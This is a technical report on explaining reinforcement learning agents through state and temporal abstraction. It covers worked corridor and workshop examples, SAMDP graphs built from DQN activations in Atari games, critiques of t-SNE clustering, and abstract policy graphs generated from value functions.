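# Explaining reinforcement learning agents by abstracting states, transitions and trajectories at several levels of detail

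## States, transitions, trajectories and what it means to abstract them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. Each time it acts, its surroundings change and it receives a reward, which is a number. Over many repetitions, it comes to favour the actions that lead to higher rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Such networks have beaten professional players at several games, but they are very hard to interpret.

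Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to give people a usable account of what a trained agent does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. One family of methods uses abstraction, replacing many situations with a few kinds of situation, or a long run of small steps with a few large ones, so that a person can understand the behaviour as a whole. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on small simulated tasks, such as grids and video games.

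### The decision process

The standard model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 received k steps from now is worth γᵏ. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when the raw observations violate this assumption, one can usually restore it by including the last few steps in the state.

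A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may be fixed or may involve chance, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Running the policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. The value function V(s) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it keeps to its policy:

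V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s ]

Abel illustrates these ideas with a textbook grid, four cells wide and three high, with one cell blocked. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and can move in four directions. Entering the top right corner earns +1, entering the cell below it earns −1, every other move earns nothing, and γ is 0.99. The shortest route to the reward takes five moves, so the best attainable value at the start, counting a single run, is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. There are two such routes, one on each side of the blocked cell, and one of them passes right next to the penalty. Two agents that take different routes can therefore have the same value at the start, so someone who knows only that value cannot tell them apart.

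### Why one decision is not enough

Much of the work on explaining agents concerns single decisions, usually through saliency maps, which are pictures of the agent's input with the influential regions highlighted. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made such maps for the game Ms. Pacman by painting out one object at a time and recording the change in the network's estimate of the chosen action's value. If the estimate drops when a pellet is removed, the pellet counted in favour of the move.

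A supervisor deciding whether to let an agent run needs to know what it will do over the next stretch of time and in situations that have not come up yet. This is close to one definition of explainability collected in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. Iyer and colleagues tested their saliency maps on forty participants, who watched five-second clips of Ms. Pacman and judged whether three saliency frames came from the same clip. The participants were right 61% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, since half of the pairs matched.

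In a second task the participants predicted the next move, half of them from screenshots and half from saliency maps of the same frames. On one trial 75% of the screenshot group expected Pacman to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the saliency group expected her to keep going down towards some pellets. In this one trial from one game, both groups seem to have supplied a plan that the few still frames didn't show, and the display influenced which plan they supplied.

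In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found a deeper problem with saliency maps in Breakout, the Atari game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A popular explanation of how agents play is that they learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps do highlight the area around the tunnel. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks, or the bricks, ball and paddle together, the highlighted area did not follow the tunnel to its new position. They also collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had supported with saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only 3 of them. Part of the problem is specific to reinforcement learning, because an agent's actions have effects that interact over long periods, whereas an image classifier only maps a picture to a label.

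Saliency maps can expose an agent that relies on the wrong part of the screen. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a study in which participants watched an overfit Breakout agent that had come to rely on hint pixels. From plain video, 67.7% of respondents thought the agent mainly followed the ball. With saliency added, most of them named the hint pixels instead. Predicting where the paddle will be ten seconds later, however, involves many decisions in a row, so it requires a description of the agent's course through its states.

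### What there is to abstract

The full course is too long to read, so something has to go, and there are three places to cut.

The first is the set of states. A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state of the original environment, called a ground state, to one abstract state. In Abel's example, an agent walks down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. Its sideways position doesn't affect how it should walk, so φ can merge each row of cells into one abstract state, reducing a grid of N × M cells to M abstract states.

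Transitions can be abstracted too. Merging states requires working out how the agent moves between the resulting groups. The result is often a policy graph, a directed graph whose nodes are abstract states and whose edges show the agent's actions and transition probabilities. Abstract policy graphs are one well-known kind. Another way to reduce the number of transitions is to let a single edge represent a course of action that lasts many steps.

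One can also abstract a trajectory, which is a recorded run, by keeping a few informative moments or summarising long stretches in a sentence. A policy graph combines many runs and supports predictions about new ones, but a shortened trajectory is evidence about the single run it came from, so generalising from it is risky.

Most of the theory of abstraction was written for a purpose other than explanation. Abel wants abstractions that an agent can discover easily, that speed up its learning or planning, and that still leave a near-optimal policy available. These criteria don't require that a person can understand the abstraction, and they use the best possible behaviour in the environment as the standard, not the behaviour of a particular trained agent. An explanation has to match the policy the agent actually has, including its mistakes. If an agent turns the wrong way in one corner of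 a maze, an abstraction for learning may merge that corner with its neighbours because the best action is the same in all of them, but an abstraction for explaining the agent should keep that corner separate.

An abstraction can also be risky for learning but useful for explanation. Abel reproduces a theorem by Lihong Li and colleagues that merging all states in which the optimal policy picks the same action does not always preserve the optimal policy, so a learner should be wary of it. But grouping states by the trained agent's own action is ideal for a person who only wants to know what the agent will do next, because the group determines the action. A small example raises doubt about whether the next action is all that person should want to know.

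### A corridor with four cells

A corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a goal after the fourth. The agent starts in cell 1 and always steps right. Its only possible trajectory is 1, 2, 3, 4, goal, which takes four steps.

Merge cells 1 and 2 into an abstract state A, and cells 3 and 4 into B. To draw the graph we need the chance that an agent in A is in B one step later. From cell 1 that chance is 0, and from cell 2 it is 1. The usual rule, which Abel states in general form, is a weighted average over the ground states inside the group:

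T(B | A, right) = w(1) × 0 + w(2) × 1, where w(1) + w(2) = 1

Each run spends one step in each cell, so the natural weight for each cell is one half, and the answer is 0.5. The same sum gives 0.5 for the move from B to the goal.

The abstract chain gives the correct average time to reach the goal. An agent that leaves A with probability 0.5 at each step stays there for 1/0.5 = 2 steps in expectation, and the same is true of B, which makes the correct total of 4. But the chain gets the spread of arrival times wrong. To be at the goal after four steps, the agent in the abstract chain must get at least two successes in four tosses of a fair coin. Of the sixteen equally likely sequences of tosses, one contains no success and four contain exactly one. So the abstract chain leaves the agent still in the corridor after four steps with probability 5/16, about 31%, when the true probability is 0.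 It also gives a 1/4 chance of arriving in two steps, which is impossible from cell 1.

| Steps taken | True chance of not having arrived | Chance in the averaged chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 5/16 |
| 6 | 0 | 7/64 |
| 8 | 0 | 9/256 |

Merging the cells hides whether the agent has just entered A or is about to leave it. The previous step would show which, because an agent that was already in A one step ago is now in cell 2 and will certainly leave. But the graph is built on the Markov assumption that the next abstract state depends only on the current one, so it leaves out the previous step. This assumption holds for the ground process but not for the merged one. Abel makes the same observation about his hallway, where no Markov transition function over the merged cells can track every ground trajectory. He calls the resulting model "wrong" but potentially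 "useful".

No choice of weights can make the agent stay in A for exactly two steps every time, because any choice gives it a fixed chance of leaving at each step. If that chance is 1, the agent stays for only one step. If it is less than 1, the agent may stay for three steps or more.

The averaged chain also gives the wrong value function, although its expected arrival time is correct. If the step into the goal has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the true values of cells 1 and 2 are 0.729 and 0.81. The averaged chain replaces both with a single value for A, 0.744.

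### The repair, and what it depends on

The solution is to measure time in units longer than a single step. An option, also called a skill, is a course of action lasting several steps. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) adopts the formulation of Richard Sutton and colleagues, in which an option has three components: a set of states in which it may begin, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination function β that gives the probability of its ending in each state it reaches.

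The option "cross A" starts in cell 1 and steps right until it reaches cell 3. The option "cross B" does the same from cell 3 to the goal. Each edge of the graph now needs a duration as well as a destination, so we replace T with p(s′, τ | s, o), the probability that option o, started in s, ends in s′ after τ steps. This is a semi-Markov decision process. "Cross A" leads from A to B and "cross B" leads from B to the goal, each in two steps with probability 1. The agent therefore reaches the goal after exactly four steps, which removes both the 5/16 and the error in the value. Crossing B is worth 0.9 on entering B, and two further discounts give a value of 0.9³ = 0.729 on entering A, which is correct for cell 1.

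This holds only if the agent always enters A at cell 1 and B at cell 3. If a run begins in cell 2, crossing A takes one step and the true total is three, so the graph is off by one. We could give the edge a distribution of durations, with one step in some runs and two in others. The graph would then be accurate over many runs, but a supervisor would be unsure about the run in progress, which is a milder form of the original problem.

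Unlike a corridor with one way in, most places can be entered from several points. Abel uses Four Rooms, a standard test grid whose rooms connect through narrow hallways. He defines an option that takes the agent from the corner of a room to one of its two exits. His sample trajectory takes seven moves, but starting from another cell in the same room could take more or fewer.

The second condition is that the agent must finish what it starts. Klissarov and colleagues note that the semi-Markov picture relies on the agent following each option until it terminates, and that it fails when options can be interrupted. If an agent is built with options, we can check its design to see whether they can be interrupted. The corridor agent, as described, has no options. It has a rule for single steps, and "cross A" is an observer's name for two of them in a row. Nothing in the agent commits it to reaching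 cell 3. If its policy sent it back from cell 2 whenever a light came on, the observer's graph would be wrong the first time that happened.

### Merging states and merging steps

The repaired graph both merges states and changes the clock. Merging states alone kept the old clock, so the description showed whether the agent was in A or B at every tick, but not its position within that group. The false 5/16 came from losing that position.

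Merging only steps leaves the cells as they are but records the agent at every second tick: in cell 1, then in cell 3, then at the goal. This chain is exact and involves no averaging, but it omits cells 2 and 4. A supervisor who finds the agent in cell 2 cannot locate it in this description, whereas groups A and B together cover every cell. Merging states therefore loses the agent's exact position within a group, while merging steps hides what happens between one decision and the next, which matters most when something dangerous can happen on the way.

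In the corridor, the two operations are compatible because the groups end where the options end. This alignment isn't guaranteed unless we design for it. If we had merged cells 2 and 3 instead, an agent finishing "cross A" would stop in the middle of a group.

### Levels, nesting and fidelity

We can merge again by combining A and B into C, the whole corridor, and the two options into "cross C", which lasts four steps. A level is one degree of detail in an explanation, and the corridor now has three: single cells, halves, and the whole. A higher level has fewer states or longer steps.

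These levels are nested, which means that each coarse abstract state is a union of whole abstract states from the level below. C, for example, consists of exactly A and B. Levels produced by merging existing groups are always nested, because cells grouped together at one level stay together at every higher level. Levels fitted separately may not be. If one level has the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} and the next has {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the coarser level splits B, the group {3, 4}, so knowing that the agent is in B does not determine its abstract state at the coarser level. Nesting does not guarantee accuracy, and a separate theory covers how errors build up over many levels.

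Hierarchical reinforcement learning may supply levels of detail for an explanation, because its higher-level policies choose options or sub-goals that lower-level policies carry out over many steps. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose joint forces mean little to an onlooker, but whose skills might be "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". They add that not all hierarchical algorithms produce behaviour that people can interpret. Saulières notes that the approach was originally designed to improve performance and generalisation on tasks that can be broken into parts, not to explain policies. An option that speeds up learning may therefore end in a state that people have no name for.

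A common measure of an explanation's quality is fidelity, the share of the agent's actions that the explanation predicts correctly, though some studies define it differently. In the corridor, every description scores 100%, because the agent always steps right and every version of the graph shows it doing so. This includes the faulty chain with its 0.5 probabilities and the single group C, which grouping states by the agent's action would also produce. A supervisor relying on the faulty chain would predict every action correctly but still wrongly expect the agent to be late nearly one time in three. Qing and colleagues report that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluating explanations, so readers have to consider a fidelity score alongside whatever the study measured about where the agent goes and when it gets there.

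## Grouping an Atari agent's states by its network activations

An agent that plays a video game from the pixels passes through far too many states to divide by eye, as we could with the corridor, and nobody knows beforehand which of them belong together. In 2016, a group of researchers at the Technion in Israel looked for the groups inside the agent's own network. They studied the deep Q-network (DQN), which had beaten earlier methods on Atari games by a wide margin. A DQN estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A state here is a short sequence of frames. The network's last hidden layer represents it as 512 numbers, called activations, and the output layer computes Q-values from them.

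In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) drew these activations as a map and interpreted it by hand. Two follow-up papers, *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), automated much of this work. The resulting graph both merges states and lengthens steps, as the repaired corridor graph did. It later served as the baseline in a user study of adjustable policy graphs.

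A DQN has no options (multi-step skills). It chooses each action separately, so the researchers inferred any skills in the graph from its behavior.

### Choosing what counts as similar

Two frames can look almost the same but require different actions. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers before the oxygen runs out. Surfacing refills the oxygen if there is a diver on board, but otherwise the player loses a life. Only a few pixels show whether there is a diver on board, so grouping frames by their pixels would put these two situations together.

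An extended version of *Graying the black box* by Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) illustrates the remedy with a small maze, in which an agent walks to a ball and back again. The state is (x, y, b), where b changes from 0 to 1 once the agent has reached the ball. The outward and return routes overlap, so groups based on position alone mix the two journeys. The researchers therefore mirrored the return journey into a space of its own beside the maze:

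φ(x, y) = (x, y) if b = 0, and (2L − x, y) if b = 1, where L is the width of the maze

Each group now lies on one leg of the trip, and the arrows between groups match the agent's skills. The researchers chose φ by hand for the maze because they knew the task. For Atari, they claimed that the DQN learns a suitable representation on its own and that its activations can replace φ.

### From activations to a map

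For each game, they let the trained agent play with 5% of its actions chosen at random and recorded 120,000 states in order. They reduced the 512 activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard linear method, and then to two with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding).

t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. As Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) set out in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, it starts by giving each pair of points xᵢ and xⱼ an affinity that shrinks with distance:

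p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summing over all k other than i

The affinity pᵢⱼ of a pair of points is the average of p(j | i) and p(i | j), divided by the number of points. On the two-dimensional map, the pair's affinity qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), where yᵢ is the position of point i. The algorithm moves the points on the map to minimise Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). This sum increases a lot when close neighbours in the original data end up far apart on the map, but only a little when points that were far apart in the original data end up close together.

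The width σᵢ depends on a setting called perplexity, which Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) describe in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* as a guess about how many close neighbours each point has. Baram and colleagues set perplexity to 30 and ran t-SNE for 3,000 iterations.

After this step, each game state is a point with three coordinates, two from the map and one that is the network's estimate of the state's value. The researchers scaled all three to the same variance.

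### Clustering frames that come in order

The next step is to group the points. The usual method, K-means, places K centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Like most clustering methods, it treats the points as independent draws and ignores their order. But consecutive game frames closely resemble each other, and when their points lie near the border between two groups, they may fall on opposite sides. Each such switch adds a transition to the graph, although nothing of interest has happened in the game.

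The researchers changed the assignment step so that it assigns each point xₜ to the centre μᵢ that minimises the sum of ‖xⱼ − μᵢ‖² over a window of 2w + 1 consecutive points, from j = t − w to j = t + w.

Suppose two centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and the agent passes through 4, 4, 6, 4, 4. Ordinary K-means assigns the 6 to the centre at 10, so the agent seems to leave its group and come straight back. With w = 1, the window around the 6 contains 4, 6 and 4. Their squared distances add up to 68 from the first centre and 88 from the second, so the 6 is assigned to the first centre, like its neighbours. However, the rule also erases real but very short visits to another situation.

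Baram and colleagues describe two other remedies. One adds a penalty to K-means whenever an assignment would make the transitions less predictable. The other starts from many small groups and merges them in pairs, with a similar penalty. They used the window for the Atari results.

### The Semi Aggregated Markov Decision Process

A semi-Markov decision process is a tuple ⟨S, Σ, P, R, γ⟩, where S is the set of ground states and Σ is the set of skills. The Semi Aggregated Markov Decision Process (SAMDP) replaces S with the set of clusters C, giving ⟨C, Σ, P, R, γ⟩.

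| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| C = {c₁, …, c_K} | Abstract states | The clusters |
| σᵢⱼ = ⟨cᵢ, πᵢⱼ, cⱼ⟩ | The skill of going from cᵢ to cⱼ, where i ≠ j | Every observed move between clusters |
| Pᵢⱼ | Chance that the agent leaves cᵢ for cⱼ | Share of departures from cᵢ |
| kᵢⱼ | Duration of the skill | Average number of steps |
| Rᵢⱼ | E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ] | Average over recorded runs |
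| γ | Discount factor | The DQN's training |

If the agent leaves c₁ 200 times and enters c₂ 150 of those times, P₁₂ is 0.75. The researchers ignored stays shorter than two steps and dropped edges with a probability below 0.1.

A skill in this model is a passage from one cluster to another. The method does not estimate the skill's policy πᵢⱼ, which is whatever the agent did on the way. Any clustering of any agent's runs will therefore produce skills, as long as the agent changes cluster at least once. For an agent trained with explicit sub-goals, one could at least compare the inferred skills with the designed ones.

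The model also stores only the average duration of each skill, but the corridor example required the whole distribution. Suppose a skill takes either one step or nine, with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. A reward of 1 at the end then has an expected discounted value of (0.9 + 0.9⁹)/2, or about 0.64. Using the average of five steps gives 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The researchers also do not claim that the model satisfies the Markov assumption. They point out that Atari games are deterministic, and so is the DQN apart from its 5% of random actions. A cluster whose outgoing edges have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 may therefore contain two kinds of situation with different continuations, as A did in the corridor. The split does not mean that the agent is undecided. The random actions also add up over a long skill, since the chance of twenty steps in a row without one is 0.95²⁰, or only 36%.

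### What they found in three games

In the first paper, the researchers did nearly all the interpreting themselves, and the last step of their procedure is "Analyze manually." For each game they wrote code to extract quantities they thought were important, such as the position of the ball in Breakout or the oxygen level in Seaquest. They coloured the map by these quantities, clicked on points to see the frames behind them, outlined groups, and decided which groups had a clear enough entrance and exit to count as options.

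Zahavy and colleagues marked nine groups of states in Breakout. In three of them, which differ in the ball's position and direction, the agent is digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once it enters these groups, it stays in them until the tunnel is open. It then moves to four other groups, in which the ball bounces above or below the bricks. The remaining two contain the starts and ends of games. The value estimate rises as the tunnel gets deeper and peaks when it opens. The map also revealed a weakness in the agent's play. With only a few bricks left, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball followed a fixed path without hitting any bricks.

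The Seaquest agent scored about 5,000 points, while human experts reach about 100,000. The groups of its states differ mainly in oxygen level and whether a diver is on board. The researchers found a refuelling option that can begin in either of two regions of the map and always ends in the same one. They also found that the agent never explored the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers, although the big bonus requires six. The network's value estimates didn't rise when a diver was available or on board, which fits with the agent collecting so few.

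The Pacman agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order, starting at the bottom left and ending at the top left. In one group of states, it hid in a corner from the ghosts. States in which a bonus box worth 100 points was visible had low value estimates. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure, which clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so the agent gets no more reward for the box than for an ordinary brick.

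These findings are useful, and the agent's score alone would not have revealed them, but they took a lot of work. Baram and colleagues called the first paper's manual reading tedious and wrote that its claim about skills lacked quantitative evidence.

The follow-up papers automated clustering the states and estimating and drawing the graph. Each node is shown as the average of all the frames in its cluster. In the Breakout graph made by Ben Zrihem and colleagues, one cluster has a single main exit and a clear average image of the ball carving the left tunnel. Two others have several exits and blurred images, and the researchers could not name a definite skill for either. A person still had to look at the images and name the skills. The researchers also chose to consider only models with 15 to 25 clusters, because they found larger ones too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple.

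### Judging the model

That range and windows from w = 1 to w = 7 give 77 combinations. Baram and colleagues ranked them on four measures and chose the one that came near the top on all four.

Value mean square error, or VMSE, compares two estimates of the value of each cluster. One is the DQN's own estimate, averaged over the states in the cluster. The other follows from the rewards, durations and transitions in the graph:

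VMSE = ‖v_DQN − v_SAMDP‖ / ‖v_DQN‖

A value of 0 means that the graph reproduces the network's estimates exactly. The papers print the formula for the second estimate as v_SAMDP = (I + γᵏP)⁻¹r, but the plus sign must be a mistake. The value of a cluster is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next cluster, v = r + γᵏPv, which rearranges to v = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹r. In the corridor, the minus sign gives the correct value of 0.729 on entering A, while the plus sign gives −0.729.

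It is hard to tell how well the model did on this measure because the papers plot the two sets of values side by side but don't report the VMSE. Zahavy and colleagues describe the values as very similar. Baram and colleagues report a high correlation, which is a weaker claim. If the graph gave exactly half the network's value for every cluster, the correlation would be perfect but the VMSE would be 0.5. The comparison also uses the network's estimates as the standard, although the first paper had found that they were wrong for the opening states of games.

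The other three measures concern simplicity. Inertia is the K-means objective, the total squared distance of the points from their centres. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next cluster is, weighted by cluster size:

e = −Σᵢ |Cᵢ| Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

The intensity factor compares transitions within clusters with transitions between them. These measures conflict, because widening the window makes the graph less tangled but the clusters less compact.

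As a check, the researchers built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none beat the chosen model on any measure. This test is easy to pass, partly because k-means is designed to reduce inertia. Neighbouring frames also resemble each other, so almost any sensible grouping would keep them together and beat a random one. A harder test would apply the same procedure to the raw pixels or to the activations of an untrained network. The papers include neither comparison, so we can't tell how much of the structure comes from training.

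In the most practical test, the "eject button", the researchers built a SAMDP from 100 runs and estimated its transitions twice, once from the best runs and once from the worst. While the agent played 60 new games, they compared its moves with both versions and stopped a game as soon as the moves looked more like those of the worst runs.

| Game | Average score, all games | Average score, games not stopped | Difference |
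|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The average score is higher because it leaves out the stopped games, which nobody took over, though Baram and colleagues call this a performance improvement. The table is better evidence that the graph can be used to recognise some bad games in progress, at least in Breakout and Seaquest, which would be valuable to a supervisor. They don't say how many games they stopped, or whether a simpler alarm, such as a fall in the network's own value estimate, would have worked as well.

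### Is the hierarchy in the network?

The first paper concludes that DQNs "aggregate the state space in a hierarchical fashion" and that this explains their success, which is a much stronger claim than that the graph is useful.

Some of the apparent structure may come from t-SNE. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped 500 points drawn from a single random cloud in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the map seemed to show dramatic clusters. They also found that the sizes of clusters on a map mean nothing and the distances between them may mean nothing. A perplexity that gave a good picture of three groups of 50 points failed when each group had 200. The Atari maps used a perplexity of 30 for 120,000 points. According to *Shape-aware stochastic neighbor embedding for robust data visualisations*, perplexities around 30 can produce spurious clusters and lose the clusters' relative placement.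 Conversely, *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents real data sets with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show.

Bergam and colleagues proved that the strength of the clustering in the original data cannot always be inferred from the map. In the formula for p(j | i), adding the same constant c to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−c / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. For example, if the squared distances are 1 within a group and 9 between groups, the distances are 1 and 3. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances makes the distances about 31.6 and 31.8, so the groups are almost indistinguishable by distance, but t-SNE produces the same map. The order of each point's neighbours does not change, so the Atari maps are still some evidence of which states the network represents most alike, but the empty space between groups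 is not evidence of a similar gap in the network's activations. Ben Zrihem and colleagues remark that t-SNE tends to separate clusters, and give this as a reason for drawing the graph on the map.

This matters for the graph as well as the picture, because the clustering uses the map's coordinates. The researchers also tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but chose the map because it was fast and gave "nice results".

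Time is another possible source of structure. When *Manifold learning for fMRI time-varying functional connectivity* applied t-SNE to brain scans taken in sequence, the similarity between successive moments dominated the map, which filled with long continuous strands. Successive Atari frames are also similar. The windowed clustering then favours groups in which the agent lingers, the selection favours predictable transitions, and the 0.1 threshold limits each cluster to ten exits. Ben Zrihem and colleagues offer the sparse transitions as a sign that the clusters are localised in time, but sparse transitions were to be expected given how they made the graph.

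The researchers made the higher level of the Breakout hierarchy by hand, placing several groups under each of "carving the tunnel" and "tunnel open". The SAMDP has only one level of 15 to 25 clusters, although the merging method that Baram and colleagues describe could have produced nested levels.

Zahavy and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the groups reflect how the network represents states. A bug in the Breakout emulator sometimes lets the ball slip through a tunnel that the agent hasn't finished. The frames still show bricks in the way, but the network gave these states a high value, like those with an open tunnel, and they formed their own cluster. The researchers infer that the representation reflects the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the network has anything like a hierarchy. The network learns to predict reward, and a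 ball above the bricks earns a lot of it, so states like these would get high values either way.

The researchers chose Pacman because DQNs play it very well and Seaquest because DQNs play it badly. They found groups and option-like behaviour in both games, so the hierarchy can't by itself explain the DQN's success in Pacman, as has been claimed.

Testing whether a network uses a structure requires changing something and observing what the agent does. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) did this in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, using a DQN variant they had designed to sort states around explicit cluster centres. In Ms. Pacman, they placed an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent repeated its old moves and passed the pellet without eating it. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangle of ships by shooting from the left.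 When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent used the same approach and failed. They concluded that the network's features were shallow and that the agent had overfitted to its training trajectories. They also mapped the activations of a more standard network, a Double DQN, for Ms. Pacman and found that these activations were not easily separable.

These results come from a few handmade situations and a different network, so they don't refute the 2016 findings, but they do suggest another reading of them. An agent that had memorised one good route would visit the same places in the same order every time, and its SAMDP would have compact clusters, few exits and low entropy. The Pacman agent, which collects its four bonus bricks at very specific times, looks rather like this. Its graph would be accurate for games that resemble the recorded ones, but a supervisor who took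 "collect the next bonus brick" to be the agent's goal could be badly wrong about what it would do if somebody moved the brick.

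## Abstract policy graphs built from the value function

With the Atari graphs, a person had to work out what each node meant from its average picture. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a program to both form the groups and describe them. Their abstract policy graph (APG) is a Markov chain of abstract states. Each node has the one action the agent takes there, and each edge shows how likely that action is to lead to another node. An APG merges states but not time steps, so each edge always represents one action.

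Ideally, two states would share a node only if they were interchangeable, that is, if the agent would choose the same actions with the same probabilities at every later step from either of them. In a deterministic environment, such groups give an exact graph, because interchangeable states lead to interchangeable states. But checking this takes a lot of computation, because it requires knowing everything that can follow from every state. Topin and Veloso instead use the value function, which gives the expected future reward from a state as a single number and which most reinforcement learning algorithms produce along with the policy. They reason that two states with similar values lead to similar rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike.

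The method needs a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a value function, and a set of recorded transitions. The states must consist of binary features, such as whether the agent holds a certain item. The transitions can come from training, because the method discards any in which the final policy would have acted differently.

### Splitting the groups

The program, APG Gen, starts with one group for each action. It then measures how much each feature affects the value within each group. For a feature f, let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of the group's transitions that start with f at 0 and at 1, and let q₀ and q₁ be the average values of the starting states in those two parts. The importance of f is

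I = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀p₁)

The formula comes from an older technique, the Feature Importance Ranking Measure, which takes the standard deviation of the average value across the feature's settings. When there are only two settings, the overall average differs from q₀ by p₁(q₀ − q₁) and from q₁ by p₀(q₀ − q₁). The variance is therefore

p₀p₁²(q₀ − q₁)² + p₁p₀²(q₀ − q₁)² = p₀p₁(q₀ − q₁)²

and its square root is the size of I. The sign shows whether the feature raises or lowers the value, but the program uses only the size.

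APG Gen finds the feature with the largest importance in any group and splits that group by the feature's value, putting the transitions with a 0 in one new group and those with a 1 in another. The feature is now constant in each new group, so its importance there is 0. APG Gen recalculates the importances of the other features in the two new groups, then splits again on the largest importance across all groups, and repeats this until none exceeds a threshold ε.

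The edge probabilities come from counting transitions, as in the Atari graphs, but this count also includes transitions within a group. Transitions that end the episode lead to a special end node.

Calculating the importance of all |F| features takes one pass through the transitions, with |F| operations per transition. Every split fixes one more feature, so the algorithm processes each transition at most |F| times. With n transitions, the worst-case running time is O(|F|²n). For 15 features and 8,192 transitions, |F|²n is about 1.8 million, which is little work for a computer.

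### A workshop with four items

Topin and Veloso tested the method on PrereqWorld, a simulated production task they designed for the purpose. The agent has to make a target item, and some items require others as prerequisites. It can hold at most one of each item. Making an item uses up each of its prerequisites with probability 1 − ρ. Every step gives a reward of −1 except the step that produces the target, and there is no discounting.

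In their four-item example, ρ is 0, so making an item always uses up its prerequisites. Item 1 is the target and requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Item 2 also requires items 3 and 4, but it is useless because nothing requires it. An agent that starts with nothing should make items 4, 3, 4 and 1, in that order. Topin and Veloso give this sequence but not the graph, so the calculation below was done by hand for this report, using their formulas and one recorded transition for each state.

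Because item 1 ends the task, there are eight non-terminal states, one for each combination of the other three items.

| Items held | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only 2 | Make 4 | −3 |
| 4, or 2 and 4 | Make 3 | −2 |
| 3, or 2 and 3 | Make 4 | −1 |
| 3 and 4, or 2, 3 and 4 | Make 1 | 0 |

Sorting by action gives three groups. Within each of the groups for making item 3 and item 1, all states have the same value, so every feature has importance 0. The group for making item 4 contains four states. The value is −3 when the agent holds nothing or only item 2, and −1 when it holds only item 3 or both items 2 and 3. For item 3, q₀ is −3, q₁ is −1, and both shares are one half, so the importance is (−3 + 1) × 1/2 = −1, which has a magnitude of 1. For item 2, both averages are −2, so the importance is 0.

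If ε is 1, nothing exceeds it, so the group isn't split. The graph has three nodes besides the end node. Half of the transitions from "make 4" lead to "make 3" and half to "make 1", so a reader can't tell which comes next. An agent that starts with nothing actually needs exactly four steps, but in this graph it has a 1/2 chance of finishing after two and a 1/4 chance of still being at work after four. This is the same flaw as in the corridor example.

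If ε is 0.5, the group splits by item 3 and the graph becomes a chain of four nodes:

make 4 (without item 3) → make 3 → make 4 (with item 3) → make 1 → end

Every edge has probability 1, and every prediction is exact. The eight states reduce to four nodes because item 2 doesn't affect what the agent does.

The threshold ε therefore sets the level of detail. The levels are nested if the transitions stay the same, because how a group splits depends only on its own contents. Lowering ε keeps the existing splits and adds more. The method can thus explain a policy at several levels, but with limits. A user can't choose the number of nodes directly, because the number at each ε depends on the values. At any ε, the graph has at least as many nodes as there are actions in use, and no edge covers more than one action. The four-item workshop has only two levels.

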